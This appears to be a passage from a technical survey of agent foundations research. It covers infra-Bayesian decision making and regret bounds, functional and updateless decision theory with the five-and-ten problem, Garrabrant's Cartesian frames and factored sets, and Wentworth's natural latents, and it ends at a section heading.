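The simplest partial hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, describes credal sets as more general than single distributions but less general than the objects that the full theory uses. Kosoy and Appel's agent follows the maximin rule, which values each action by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set and picks the action with the highest value.

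```
E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

best action = argmax over a of E_Ψ(a)[reward]

Ψ(a) is the credal set of outcomes if the agent does a
```

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6. The first bet in the table is the one from the beginning of this report, which was worth 1 when p was 0.6.

| Choice | Expected gain | At p = 0.4 | At p = 0.6 | Worst case |
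|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 3 on heads, lose 2 on tails | 5p − 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gain 3 on heads, lose 1 on tails | 4p − 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Even bet of 1 on heads | 2p − 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Even bet of 1 on tails | 1 − 2p | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Both even bets together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sit out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the bet that gains 3 or loses 1, and is indifferent to the one that gains 3 or loses 2. It refuses an even bet on either side, whereas a Bayesian always finds at least one side acceptable. But it is indifferent to taking both sides at once, because the uncertainty cancels out. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty for which nobody has grounds to assign probabilities.

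Nature may choose a new p from the interval for every toss, rather than keeping one fixed but unknown value, and may base the choice on what the agent did before. The hypothesis can therefore be true of a world that the agent could never model in full. Realizability is weaker but still required, because at least one hypothesis must allow whatever happens. The hypothesis that anything can happen always meets this condition, but it is useless because its worst case is as bad as possible. The agent does well only if its hypotheses include true regularities strong enough to act on.

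Regret needs a new definition too. Appel and Kosoy compare the agent's reward with the amount that the hypothesis M guarantees:

```
value(M)  = the highest worst-case expected reward that any action has under M

regret(M) = T × value(M) − expected total reward over T rounds,
            in the environment, among those M allows, that makes this largest
```

If an agent has low regret for every hypothesis on its list, its average reward is about as high as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis, and may be higher when the environment is not adversarial.

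### Updating without abandoning the plan

Agents that reason with sets of distributions have trouble learning from evidence. One example is a variant of an urn problem by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, guesses its colour, and wins 1 if the guess is right.

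Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to say "red", it wins on red and yellow, which has a probability of only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. If it plans to say "black", it wins on black and yellow, which always has a probability of 2/3. So it plans to say "black". Suppose it then learns that the ball is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. The chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Under the maximin rule, the agent now prefers "red", so it drops the plan it had good reason to choose.

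Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of the reward in the branch that did not happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the rule in this form, before a final rescaling:

```
(λμ, b)  →  ( λμ·L,  b + λμ((1 − L)·g) )

μ  a probability distribution        λ  its weight
b  reward already settled            g  the reward function
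L  1 for histories that fit the observation, 0 for the others
```

With n black balls, the settled reward is (60 − n)/90, the probability that the ball would have been yellow. Saying "red" is worth 30/90 + (60 − n)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, while saying "black" is worth n/90 + (60 − n)/90 = 2/3 whatever n is, so the agent sticks to its plan and says "black". The drawback is that its choice depends on what it would have won in a case it knows did not occur, as it does in updateless decision theory.

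### Newcomb's problem

Infra-Bayesianism also covers environments that respond to what the agent is going to do. AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI safety research, introduced the theory with environments that can simulate the agent's future behaviour and treat it better or worse accordingly. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars. A very accurate predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in an opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the opaque box contains, yet people who take only the opaque box nearly always end up richer than people who take both.

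The agent's credal set includes a world in which the predictor expected one box and a world in which it expected two. If the predictor is perfect, plain maximin gives the wrong answer, because the worst case for taking one box is that it is empty. But two of the four combinations of prediction and choice can't happen, because the predictor would be wrong. Kosoy and Appel assign these combinations an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana.

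| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, plain rule | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, plain rule | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One box, with Nirvana | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, with Nirvana | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With Nirvana in place, the agent takes one box, because an impossible outcome has been removed from the minimum. The agent considers only the worst case, which is never an infinite reward, so it isn't choosing one box in the hope of getting that reward.

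Aryal and colleagues tested their agent with an imperfect predictor, which is right with probability α. The opaque box contains 10 or nothing, and the transparent box contains 1. An agent that always takes one box expects 10α, and an agent that always takes both expects 10(1 − α) + 1, so taking one box is better when α exceeds 0.55. With Newcomb's original amounts, the threshold is 0.5005. Their agent made the best choice at every accuracy they tested.

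Aryal and colleagues credit infra-Bayesian decision theory with choosing correctly and for the right reason, but their test is weak evidence for that. They told the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how predictions depend on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Calculating the expected reward of each policy, without considering a worst case, gives the same answers. It is harder to discover from experience that a predictor is at work. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that common reinforcement learning methods, which learn a value for each action, may never settle on the best policy in environments with predictors.

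### Finding oneself in the physics

Naturalised induction, a problem on MIRI's 2014 list, is the question of what should replace AIXI's hypotheses, which all place the agent outside the world. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses that each cover both the results of computations and the state of the physical world. An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical world carries out.

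In a rough illustration, an agent has not worked out whether a certain program outputs 0 or 1, and the world contains a lamp. One hypothesis is that the lamp is lit exactly when the program outputs 1, and another is that it is lit whatever the program outputs. Under the first hypothesis, the lamp's state depends on the program's output, which is evidence that something in the world runs the program. The lamp gives no such evidence under the second. The agent locates itself in the same way, by finding where the universe runs the agent's program, and it needs no special input or output channels to do so.

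The agent's preferences concern which computations run and what they output, so its hypotheses can describe physics in entirely different terms. This deals with ontology identification, the problem of identifying what counts as a diamond in an unfamiliar physics, by changing what goals refer to. The approach suits goals about people, if a mind is a kind of computation, but anyone who wanted an agent to make diamonds would first have to restate that goal in terms of computations.

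The original theory's monotonicity requirement meant that the agent could never consider a universe worse for running more computations. Roughly, this is because each hypothesis sets only a minimum on what the universe computes. If extra computations could be bad, the worst case would always include them, whatever the agent did. Human preferences are not monotonic. If a mind in agony is a computation, a monotonic agent must consider a universe that contains it at least as good as the same universe without it. This is a serious defect in a theory meant to support Physicalist Superimitation, since an agent that can't represent the wish to prevent suffering can't act on its user's values.

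Marcus Ogren, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), calls this the biggest limitation of the earlier formulation and offers new definitions that remove it. The new definitions answer the objection about suffering, but they don't show that an agent can learn. Kosoy has pointed out that traps prevent a physicalist agent, in general, from learning which physical universe it is in. She has looked instead for guarantees about what it can learn of mathematics, assuming it has ample computing power and its computations have no side effects.

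### Regret bounds since 2024

Most of the recent theorems are about simpler agents. In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studied a gambler who faces slot machines, each with a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes. She proved an upper bound on regret for hypotheses with a roughly linear structure, and lower bounds for some special cases.

Appel and Kosoy generalised this the following year, with some funding from MIRI. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, a quantity from conventional learning theory that measures how far an agent can earn well and gather information at the same time. The coefficient is roughly the regret that the best choice of actions still leaves against hypotheses that look the same as the agent's current beliefs to within ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate its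 environment well enough, the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T raised to any fixed power less than 1.

The estimation method is a prediction market, partly inspired by logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor that profits if it is true and the market's odds contradict it. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never grows, so no bettor can keep profiting. The method also needs a pessimistic bettor. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that a machine pays at least 0.7, the machine pays 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic, so the pessimist profits until the odds come down.

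In one application, an agent acts in T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, and nature picks each transition from a set of allowed distributions. The bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors, are:

```
earlier work:       H² × (S·A)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)
Appel and Kosoy:    H × (S³·A·T)^(1/2)
```

The new bound grows more slowly with T but much faster with the number of states. If we remove a factor of H that appears in the older bound only because it scales rewards differently, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows with the square root of T.

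"Ambiguous Online Learning" leaves out actions and probabilities and asks how many mistakes a learner makes when it predicts a set of possible outcomes. The set α must contain what actually happens, y, and must not include anything that the true hypothesis h* rules out for the case x:

```
y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)
```

After "2=" at the start of a Python file, the only legal symbol is another "=", while after "2==" many symbols are legal. Kosoy proved that, for any class of hypotheses, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded by a constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class and that there are finitely many possible outcomes.

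Learning sets of possible answers can be much harder than learning single answers. In one of Kosoy's examples, each of n positions shows 0 or 1, and exactly one of them can never show 0. A position that has only ever shown 1 may be the restricted one, or its 0 may not have come up yet. With 1,000 positions and a million rounds, a learner can be forced into 999 mistakes. In the conventional setting, where each hypothesis gives one answer per case, a learner with 1,000 hypotheses needs to make at most 9 mistakes.

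### Prediction that runs on a computer

Kosoy's 2026 work addresses how much computation prediction requires. She observes that Solomonoff's predictor has strong guarantees but nobody can run it, while deep learning works very well in practice but has few strong guarantees on its mistakes. Her predictors are meant to have strong guarantees and also work well in practice, for sequences with enough structure.

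Solomonoff measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, which no algorithm can compute in general. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) replaces this with measures from stringology, the study of algorithms on strings. One is the size m of the smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each build a string by joining earlier ones. For example, the Thue–Morse sequence, 01101001…, is built by repeatedly appending a copy of the sequence so far with every bit flipped. Two rules are enough for each doubling, so about 40 rules generate the first 1,048,576 bits. The paper's prediction algorithm, which uses LZ77, a compression method behind the ZIP format, makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes on a sequence of length n. For these bits, m log n is about 800. An older predictor based on a related method has an error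 bound of about n/√(log n) on such sequences, which grows almost as fast as n.

Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, studies sequences built by interleaving, in which a symbol may depend on earlier symbols at regular intervals. One measure of their complexity is the size of the smallest automaton that can compute any symbol by reading the digits of its position from right to left in some base k. A more general measure, arithmetic repetition complexity, counts the equations that determine the sequence, each of which either fixes one symbol or makes two evenly spaced subsequences equal. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction III*, allows only a few interleaving patterns to gain speed.

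| Measure of complexity, m | Mistakes over n symbols | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line program | O(m log n) | O(m log n) |
| Automaton reading right to left in base k | O(km log(km) log n) | O(m(k log m log n + (log n)²)) |
| Arithmetic repetition | O(m log n) | No useful bound |
| Layered interleaving | Nearly proportional to m | Nearly proportional to m, but exponential in the number of allowed patterns |

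On highly structured sequences, the predictor for layered interleaving runs in time nearly proportional to n and needs very little memory. It is an open problem whether a more general measure must take more time or memory. The bounds hold for every sequence, but for a random sequence, m is so large that they guarantee nothing useful. These predictors also take no actions and do not use credal sets, so they don't supply the efficient algorithm that the 2025 regret bounds lack.

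### How far this is from a working agent

Kosoy treats infra-Bayesianism as an ideal that real systems could approximate, much as others treat Bayesian reasoning. Sceptics doubt that the first dangerous AI systems will be coherent enough for any such ideal to describe them. The theorems can't resolve this doubt because they concern agents designed to follow the theory, and Aryal and colleagues know of only one such agent, their own.

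An agent chooses between two slot machines. In a safe world, the machines pay 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats which world it is in as Knightian uncertainty, while the Bayesian agents assign it a probability. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky had a median regret of about 610, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the correct probability, because it kept avoiding a risk that was rarely present.

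The comparison depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent's prior is. The reported figures imply that each pull of the trapped machine adds 9.6 to expected regret and each needless avoidance of it adds 0.4. A Bayesian agent that gave the risky world a probability above about 4% would have been cautious too. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need such a probability, which helps most when nobody can reasonably estimate it to within a few per cent.

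In another test, one machine pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities can change at every step. The agent always picks the second machine, as a Bayesian with a uniform prior would. It doesn't switch even if the first machine keeps paying more, since an adversary could be luring it. The program works only for decisions with finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and no state that carries over from one choice to the next. Aryal and colleagues report that their bounds on the agent's regret still grow linearly with time, and that they have begun to extend the program to multi-step decisions.

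## Why did attention move from decision theory to abstraction?

Kosoy and Appel's agents take one box in Newcomb's problem as a by-product of a theory of learning, whereas MIRI's researchers had started from the question of how an agent should choose. The usual way to compare two actions is to imagine each while holding the rest of the world fixed. This works only if nothing else depends on how the agent decides. Programs are easy to copy and often easy to predict, so parts of a program's world may reflect its decision before it makes it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) expected AI systems to face such situations often, with each other and with programmers who act on predictions of what their systems will do.

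### Three ways to imagine doing otherwise

Evidential, causal and functional decision theory all tell an agent to maximise expected utility. They differ in how the agent should picture the action it is considering:

```
evidential:  argmax[a] E[ V | Act = a ]
causal:      argmax[a] E[ V | do(Act = a) ]
functional:  argmax[a] E[ V | do(output of this decision function = a) ]

V          the value of the outcome
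do(X = a)  set X to a, update whatever depends on X, and hold the rest fixed
```

An evidential agent chooses the action that would be the best news. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't remove it. A causal agent avoids this mistake by counting only the effects of its physical action.

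The causal agent goes wrong when somebody can predict it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of an old story, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo for 1,000 dollars, and she values survival at 1,000,000 dollars. Death predicts people perfectly, so he will be wherever she is. A causal traveller imagines changing her own location while Death's stays fixed, so whichever city she expects to be in, she has a reason to choose the other. Somebody then offers her, for 1 dollar, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Letting it decide would give her a 50% chance of survival, but she turns it down. If she thinks Death will be in Damascus with probability q, she calculates her chance of survival as q in Aleppo and 1 − q in Damascus, and one of these is always at least 50%. The coin therefore looks worthless to her, although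 she also believes that she is certain to die without it.

An agent who follows functional decision theory treats her choice as the output of a function, and assumes that everything that depends on the function would change if the output did. If she had decided differently, Death's appointment book would have been different too. She therefore stays in Damascus, saves the 1,000 dollars, and would buy the coin. She also cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself.

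Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, extends the idea to what the agent has observed. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards an honest estimate. If Alice holds a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden, because she acts on the plan she would have chosen before the draw.

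Following such plans can look perverse. Suppose a blackmailer starts a program that will do an agent 1,000,000 dollars of damage unless the agent pays 1,000, and that she does this only to people she predicts will pay. The functional agent refuses, even after being blackmailed, provided that the blackmailer wrongly picks non-payers less than one time in a thousand. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a decision theorist's critique, gives the conventional view that paying is rational, and that it can be better to be irrational if other people know it. Both sides agree that agents disposed to refuse tend to end up richer, but they disagree about whether that makes refusing rational.

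### Five dollars or ten

Yudkowsky and Soares did not solve the 2014 agenda's problem of logical counterfactuals, which is how to reason about a fixed function giving a different output. This is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336. Their formula works if somebody supplies a graph of what depends on the function's output, and they called working out that graph from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. They thought the difficulty was technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

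The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant work through, suggests that the difficulty goes deeper. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the universe's:

```
Agent:     search for a proof of
             "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y"   with x > y
           if the search finds one, take 5; otherwise take 10

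Universe:  pay out the value of the bill that the agent takes
```

It seems the search should fail and the agent should take the 10. But let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the universe pays 5. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
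3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this argument, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.

Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, though it contains no error.

The design favours the 5 because the agent takes it upon finding a proof, but a more even-handed design helps only in easy cases. An agent that searches short proofs first, and acts on whatever it proves about the two bills, takes the 10 here because the sensible proof is very short. If the universe computes the same payouts with a more complicated program, the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one barely changes in length.

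Adding doubt doesn't reliably help either. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an evidential agent that chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, it infers that taking the $100 would mean a cosmic ray had struck, leaving it $900 worse off. So it takes the $1, which makes its belief correct.

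Researchers can also force an agent to try each action at random now and then, but this gives it data only about unplanned actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, but would not hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy.

Whoever sets the problem can easily see that the agent should take the 10, because they have already separated the agent from the rest of the universe and can try different agents in its place. The agent is inside that universe and cannot do this. Experiments don't help either, because nobody can make a fixed function return a different answer to see what happens, the way they could flip a switch to test whether it controls a lamp. Rival accounts of logical counterfactuals could therefore agree on every observation,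 which is probably one reason none has won general acceptance.

### Planning everything in advance

Updateless decision theory requires the agent's earlier self to foresee every situation, and the number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of actions. An agent that acts three times, with a yes-or-no observation between actions, can reach 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 positions. With two possible actions in each, it has 2⁷ = 128 policies. If it acts ten times, there are 1,023 positions and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. Learning can't solve this without assumptions about the world, because an environment that reacts to policies could reward exactly one of them and punish all the others. A workable version has to rule out such environments, and deciding which environments to allow is a question for learning theory.

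In a mixed population, causal agents can have no reason to adopt functional decision theory, although Yudkowsky and Soares criticise causal decision theory on the grounds that a causal agent, given the chance, would rewrite itself to stop using it in future dilemmas. An example is a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1,001,000 and the other player nothing. Agents are paired at random from a population that is 90% functional and 10% causal, and nobody can tell which kind an opponent is. The functional agents do best by all cooperating, which earns them 900,000 on average. The causal agents defect and average 901,000, so none of them would gain by converting. A defender can reply that the causal agents profit only because they are few and nobody recognises them, like any successful cheat. Topper (2020),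 in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, had functional decision theory compete directly with its rivals in a simulation, and argues that it also does well on more classical problems in game theory. The outcome of such a contest depends on whether agents recognise each other and whose choices depend on whose, both of which the programmer has to decide.

### Why concepts came first

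Updateless decision theory is limited because an agent can't plan for possibilities it can't represent. Demski and Garrabrant's survey goes directly from this limit to the problem of modelling a world bigger than the agent. The Alignment Forum's entry on *agent foundations* lists that problem first among the field's confusions and suggests studying the abstractions a mind would use.

John Wentworth made a broader case in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He begins with a plan he considers obviously bad, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and an AI system learns to pursue the good ones. People sometimes approve of things that only look good, and the system may learn a goal that fits the labels in training but not elsewhere. Such mismatches do little harm until something optimises hard for the proxy. As the story goes, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it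 made and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded it for weight and got lumps of steel.

Wentworth doesn't think every measure has to fail in this way. Suppose an engineer wants a device's stray radio signal to reveal nothing about an internal signal, and checks that the two are uncorrelated. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the stray signal is its square, the correlation is zero. An eavesdropper can still tell whether the internal signal is 0, which gives her about 0.92 bits of information. If the mutual information is zero, she can't learn anything about the internal signal from the stray one, however she analyses it. Wentworth calls a definition that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name". He wants one for human values, or for something that points to them. He also wants one for goals, so that researchers could look inside a trained system for goals nobody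 intended. The search leads to more basic notions, including abstraction and counterfactuals.

He answers the objection that people had good nails long before anyone had a theory of markets, and secure one-time pads before anyone could prove them secure. He replies that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and that without a theory nobody would know until too late whether an AI system was one of the lucky cases. This argument supports foundational theory in general but does not favour abstraction over counterfactuals.

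The argument for studying abstraction is that people's goals refer to things such as trees and persons, so an AI system that acts on those goals needs matching concepts, even for odd cases such as stumps and bonsai. This is the problem of ontology identification in the 2014 agenda. Wentworth first asks what a concept is and why two minds that learn separately should both form one for trees. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that certain ways of summarising the world are useful to almost any mind, so people and AI systems will tend to settle on the same concepts. The 2023 version of his yearly plan is to first clear up confusions about agency and abstraction, and then look through an AI system's internal concepts for a suitable target.

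Researchers can also check ideas about abstraction against examples. To find a True Name, Wentworth advises comparing many instances of an idea, then testing the definition by both proof and experiment. Researchers can study many trees and many minds that have learned about trees. Decision theorists, however, reason about a function giving an output that it does not give, and there are no instances of that to study.

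### Garrabrant redraws the boundary

Garrabrant made a related move in 2020, while still at MIRI. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has no clear boundary between itself and the world, and his Cartesian frames allow many ways to draw one. A frame over a set of possible worlds consists of the agent's options, the environment's options, and a rule that assigns one world to each pair of options.

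A frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the environment's. Suppose a watchman can lock a door or leave it open, on a night when a thief may or may not come. No world in the "lock" row contains a theft, so the watchman can ensure that there is none. If he can see the thief coming, the table has more rows, such as "lock only if the thief comes", and Garrabrant defines observation by the presence of such rows. Anyone can draw a different table over the same worlds, such as one where the agent is the watchman and the door together.

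Finite factored sets, which Garrabrant presented in 2021, leave out the agent and concern which variables are basic. A factorisation is a list of questions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one element of the set. For the four possible results of tossing coins A and B, "how did A land?" and "how did B land?" form a factorisation. So do "how did A land?" and "did the coins match?", because the two answers together determine B. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Both coins therefore come before the match on the first factorisation, while A and the match come before B on the second.

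Probabilities can help decide between factorisations, because variables whose histories share no factor must be independent. Suppose coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B, independently, 60% of the time. The coins match 60% of the time when A lands heads and 40% when it lands tails. Whether they match therefore depends on A, so the two variables can't both be basic factors. In this way, frequencies alone give evidence about which variables come before others.

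Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs, from which Yudkowsky and Soares borrowed the do operation, also provides a way to infer order from probabilities, but it starts from variables chosen in advance. In a finite factored set, any way of dividing up the possibilities counts as a variable, so the choice of concepts becomes part of the problem. This brings Garrabrant close to Wentworth's question, though Garrabrant's theory does not determine which variables a mind would find useful. It also does not determine what would have happened if the agent in the five-and-ten problem had taken the other bill.

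### Decision theory since

Those who still work on decision theory rely more on learning and measurement. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality (2023) is about agents that face one decision after another and can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Each hypothesis recommends actions and promises rewards. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the promised rewards. In a repeated five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 10 dollars would eventually be tested and pass, so the agent would not stay stuck on the 5. Because the agent learns from what happened when it took the 10, it doesn't need a logical counterfactual, but this works only for choices that come up many times.

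In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and put them to language models from several companies. Some questions have answers that decision theorists of every school accept, and others ask for an opinion where the schools disagree. The models' opinions varied widely but were consistent across types of question. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions leaned more towards evidential decision theory. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation is weak evidence that better reasoning leads to evidential decision theory. A model's stated opinion is also a poor guide to how it would act against a copy of itself.

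The 2014 agenda's question about logical counterfactuals is still open. Most researchers set it aside, without showing that it was misconceived, to work on problems where they could show progress with proofs or experiments. It is harder to judge whether the question has become less urgent. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the subject mattered because AI systems would meet copies and predictors of themselves, and developers now routinely run many copies of one model at once. But these models choose by dispositions acquired in training, not by searching for proofs about their own code, so they are unlikely to take the 5 for the reason the agent in the five-and-ten problem does.

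## What does the theory of natural abstractions prove, and does it hold in practice?

The hypothesis Wentworth proposed to explain why separate minds should form the same concept of a tree is really three claims, and any of them could fail while the others held. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, his introduction to the project, contains all three:

- Abstractability: whatever matters about a system far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. A planet's path depends on the mass and position of its sun, and hardly at all on how the sun's atoms are arranged.
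- Convergence: minds of many different designs learn approximately the same summaries.
- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people ordinarily use.

In slides for a talk, Wentworth claims only that most human concepts work this way. He regards the hypothesis as an empirical claim that needs testing, so theorems can't establish it, though they can establish what two minds must have in common before one can translate the other's concepts. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of his work, therefore separates the hypothesis that many minds converge on the same concepts from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those concepts. The description could be wrong even if the minds do converge.

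### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

```
mediation:   I(X₁ ; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med

redundancy:  H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red   and   H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red
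```

The mediation error ε_med is the information the two parts still share once we know Λ. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when we see only one part. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any fair-sized region of the gas gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about a distant region.

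Suppose somebody tosses a coin 1,000 times, its bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and we split the tosses into two batches of 500. The share of heads in a batch is typically within about 0.02 of the bias. The batches share about 3.4 bits of information, because 70% heads in one makes about 70% likely in the other. The exact bias is a perfect mediator, since the tosses are independent once we know it. But it fails redundancy completely, because no finite number of tosses can fix every decimal place of the bias. We have to round it, and this creates a trade-off:

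| What Λ records | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 | Infinite |
| The bias to the nearest tenth | A little over 0.5 bits | A little under 0.5 bits |
| Whether the bias is above one half | About 2.5 bits | About 0.06 bits |

Batches four times as long would let us round to the nearest twentieth with about the same errors. The latent would carry more information, but about half a bit of error would remain in each column.

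How we divide up the observations also matters. If we treated each toss as a separate part, redundancy would fail badly, because one toss gives very little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few large chunks, partly because their proven error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows.

### What two agents must share

Their central theorem connects any variable Λ that satisfies mediation with any variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy:

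```
H(Λ′ | Λ)  ≤  ε_med + 2ε_red
```

In other words, the mediator almost determines the redundant variable. When the errors are zero, the proof takes three steps:

1. We can calculate Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two calculations always agree.
2. Fix a value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so the results of the two calculations are independent too.
3. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant. So each value of Λ allows only one value of Λ′.

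Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two batches of 1,000 coin tosses, where Λ is the coin's exact bias and Λ′ is whether the first batch had more heads or tails. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

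They apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned different models of the same world. The agents must make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, so they must also agree on how to divide the world into those parts. Each agent's latent must account for everything the parts share, so both latents satisfy mediation. Under these conditions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

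The "if" follows from the central theorem. For the "only if", suppose Bob's latent is a copy of X₁. This copy is a mediator, because once we know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice must therefore be able to calculate her latent from X₁. Bob could also have copied X₂, so she must be able to calculate it from X₂ too, and these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural, so the theorem covers an AI system that stores its knowledge in a strange form, provided that a person's concept is natural and the system's latents explain all the interaction between the two parts. But the theorem shows only that a translation exists. It gives no method for finding one, and the translation might be too complicated for anyone to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

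The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but not in the agents' agreement about the observations. This is a serious restriction, since a person and an AI system will hardly ever make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) had already reported a similar weakness in an earlier version, which assumed that both agents' latents were natural. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, one participant concedes that the gap remains but suggests that a version based on Solomonoff's theory could get around it in some cases. The same discussion raises a problem for using the theorem in alignment: people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't determine. Redundancy requires that the observations fix the concept, so a diamond and a fake that look the same to every sensor would count as the same thing.

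### When there is no natural latent

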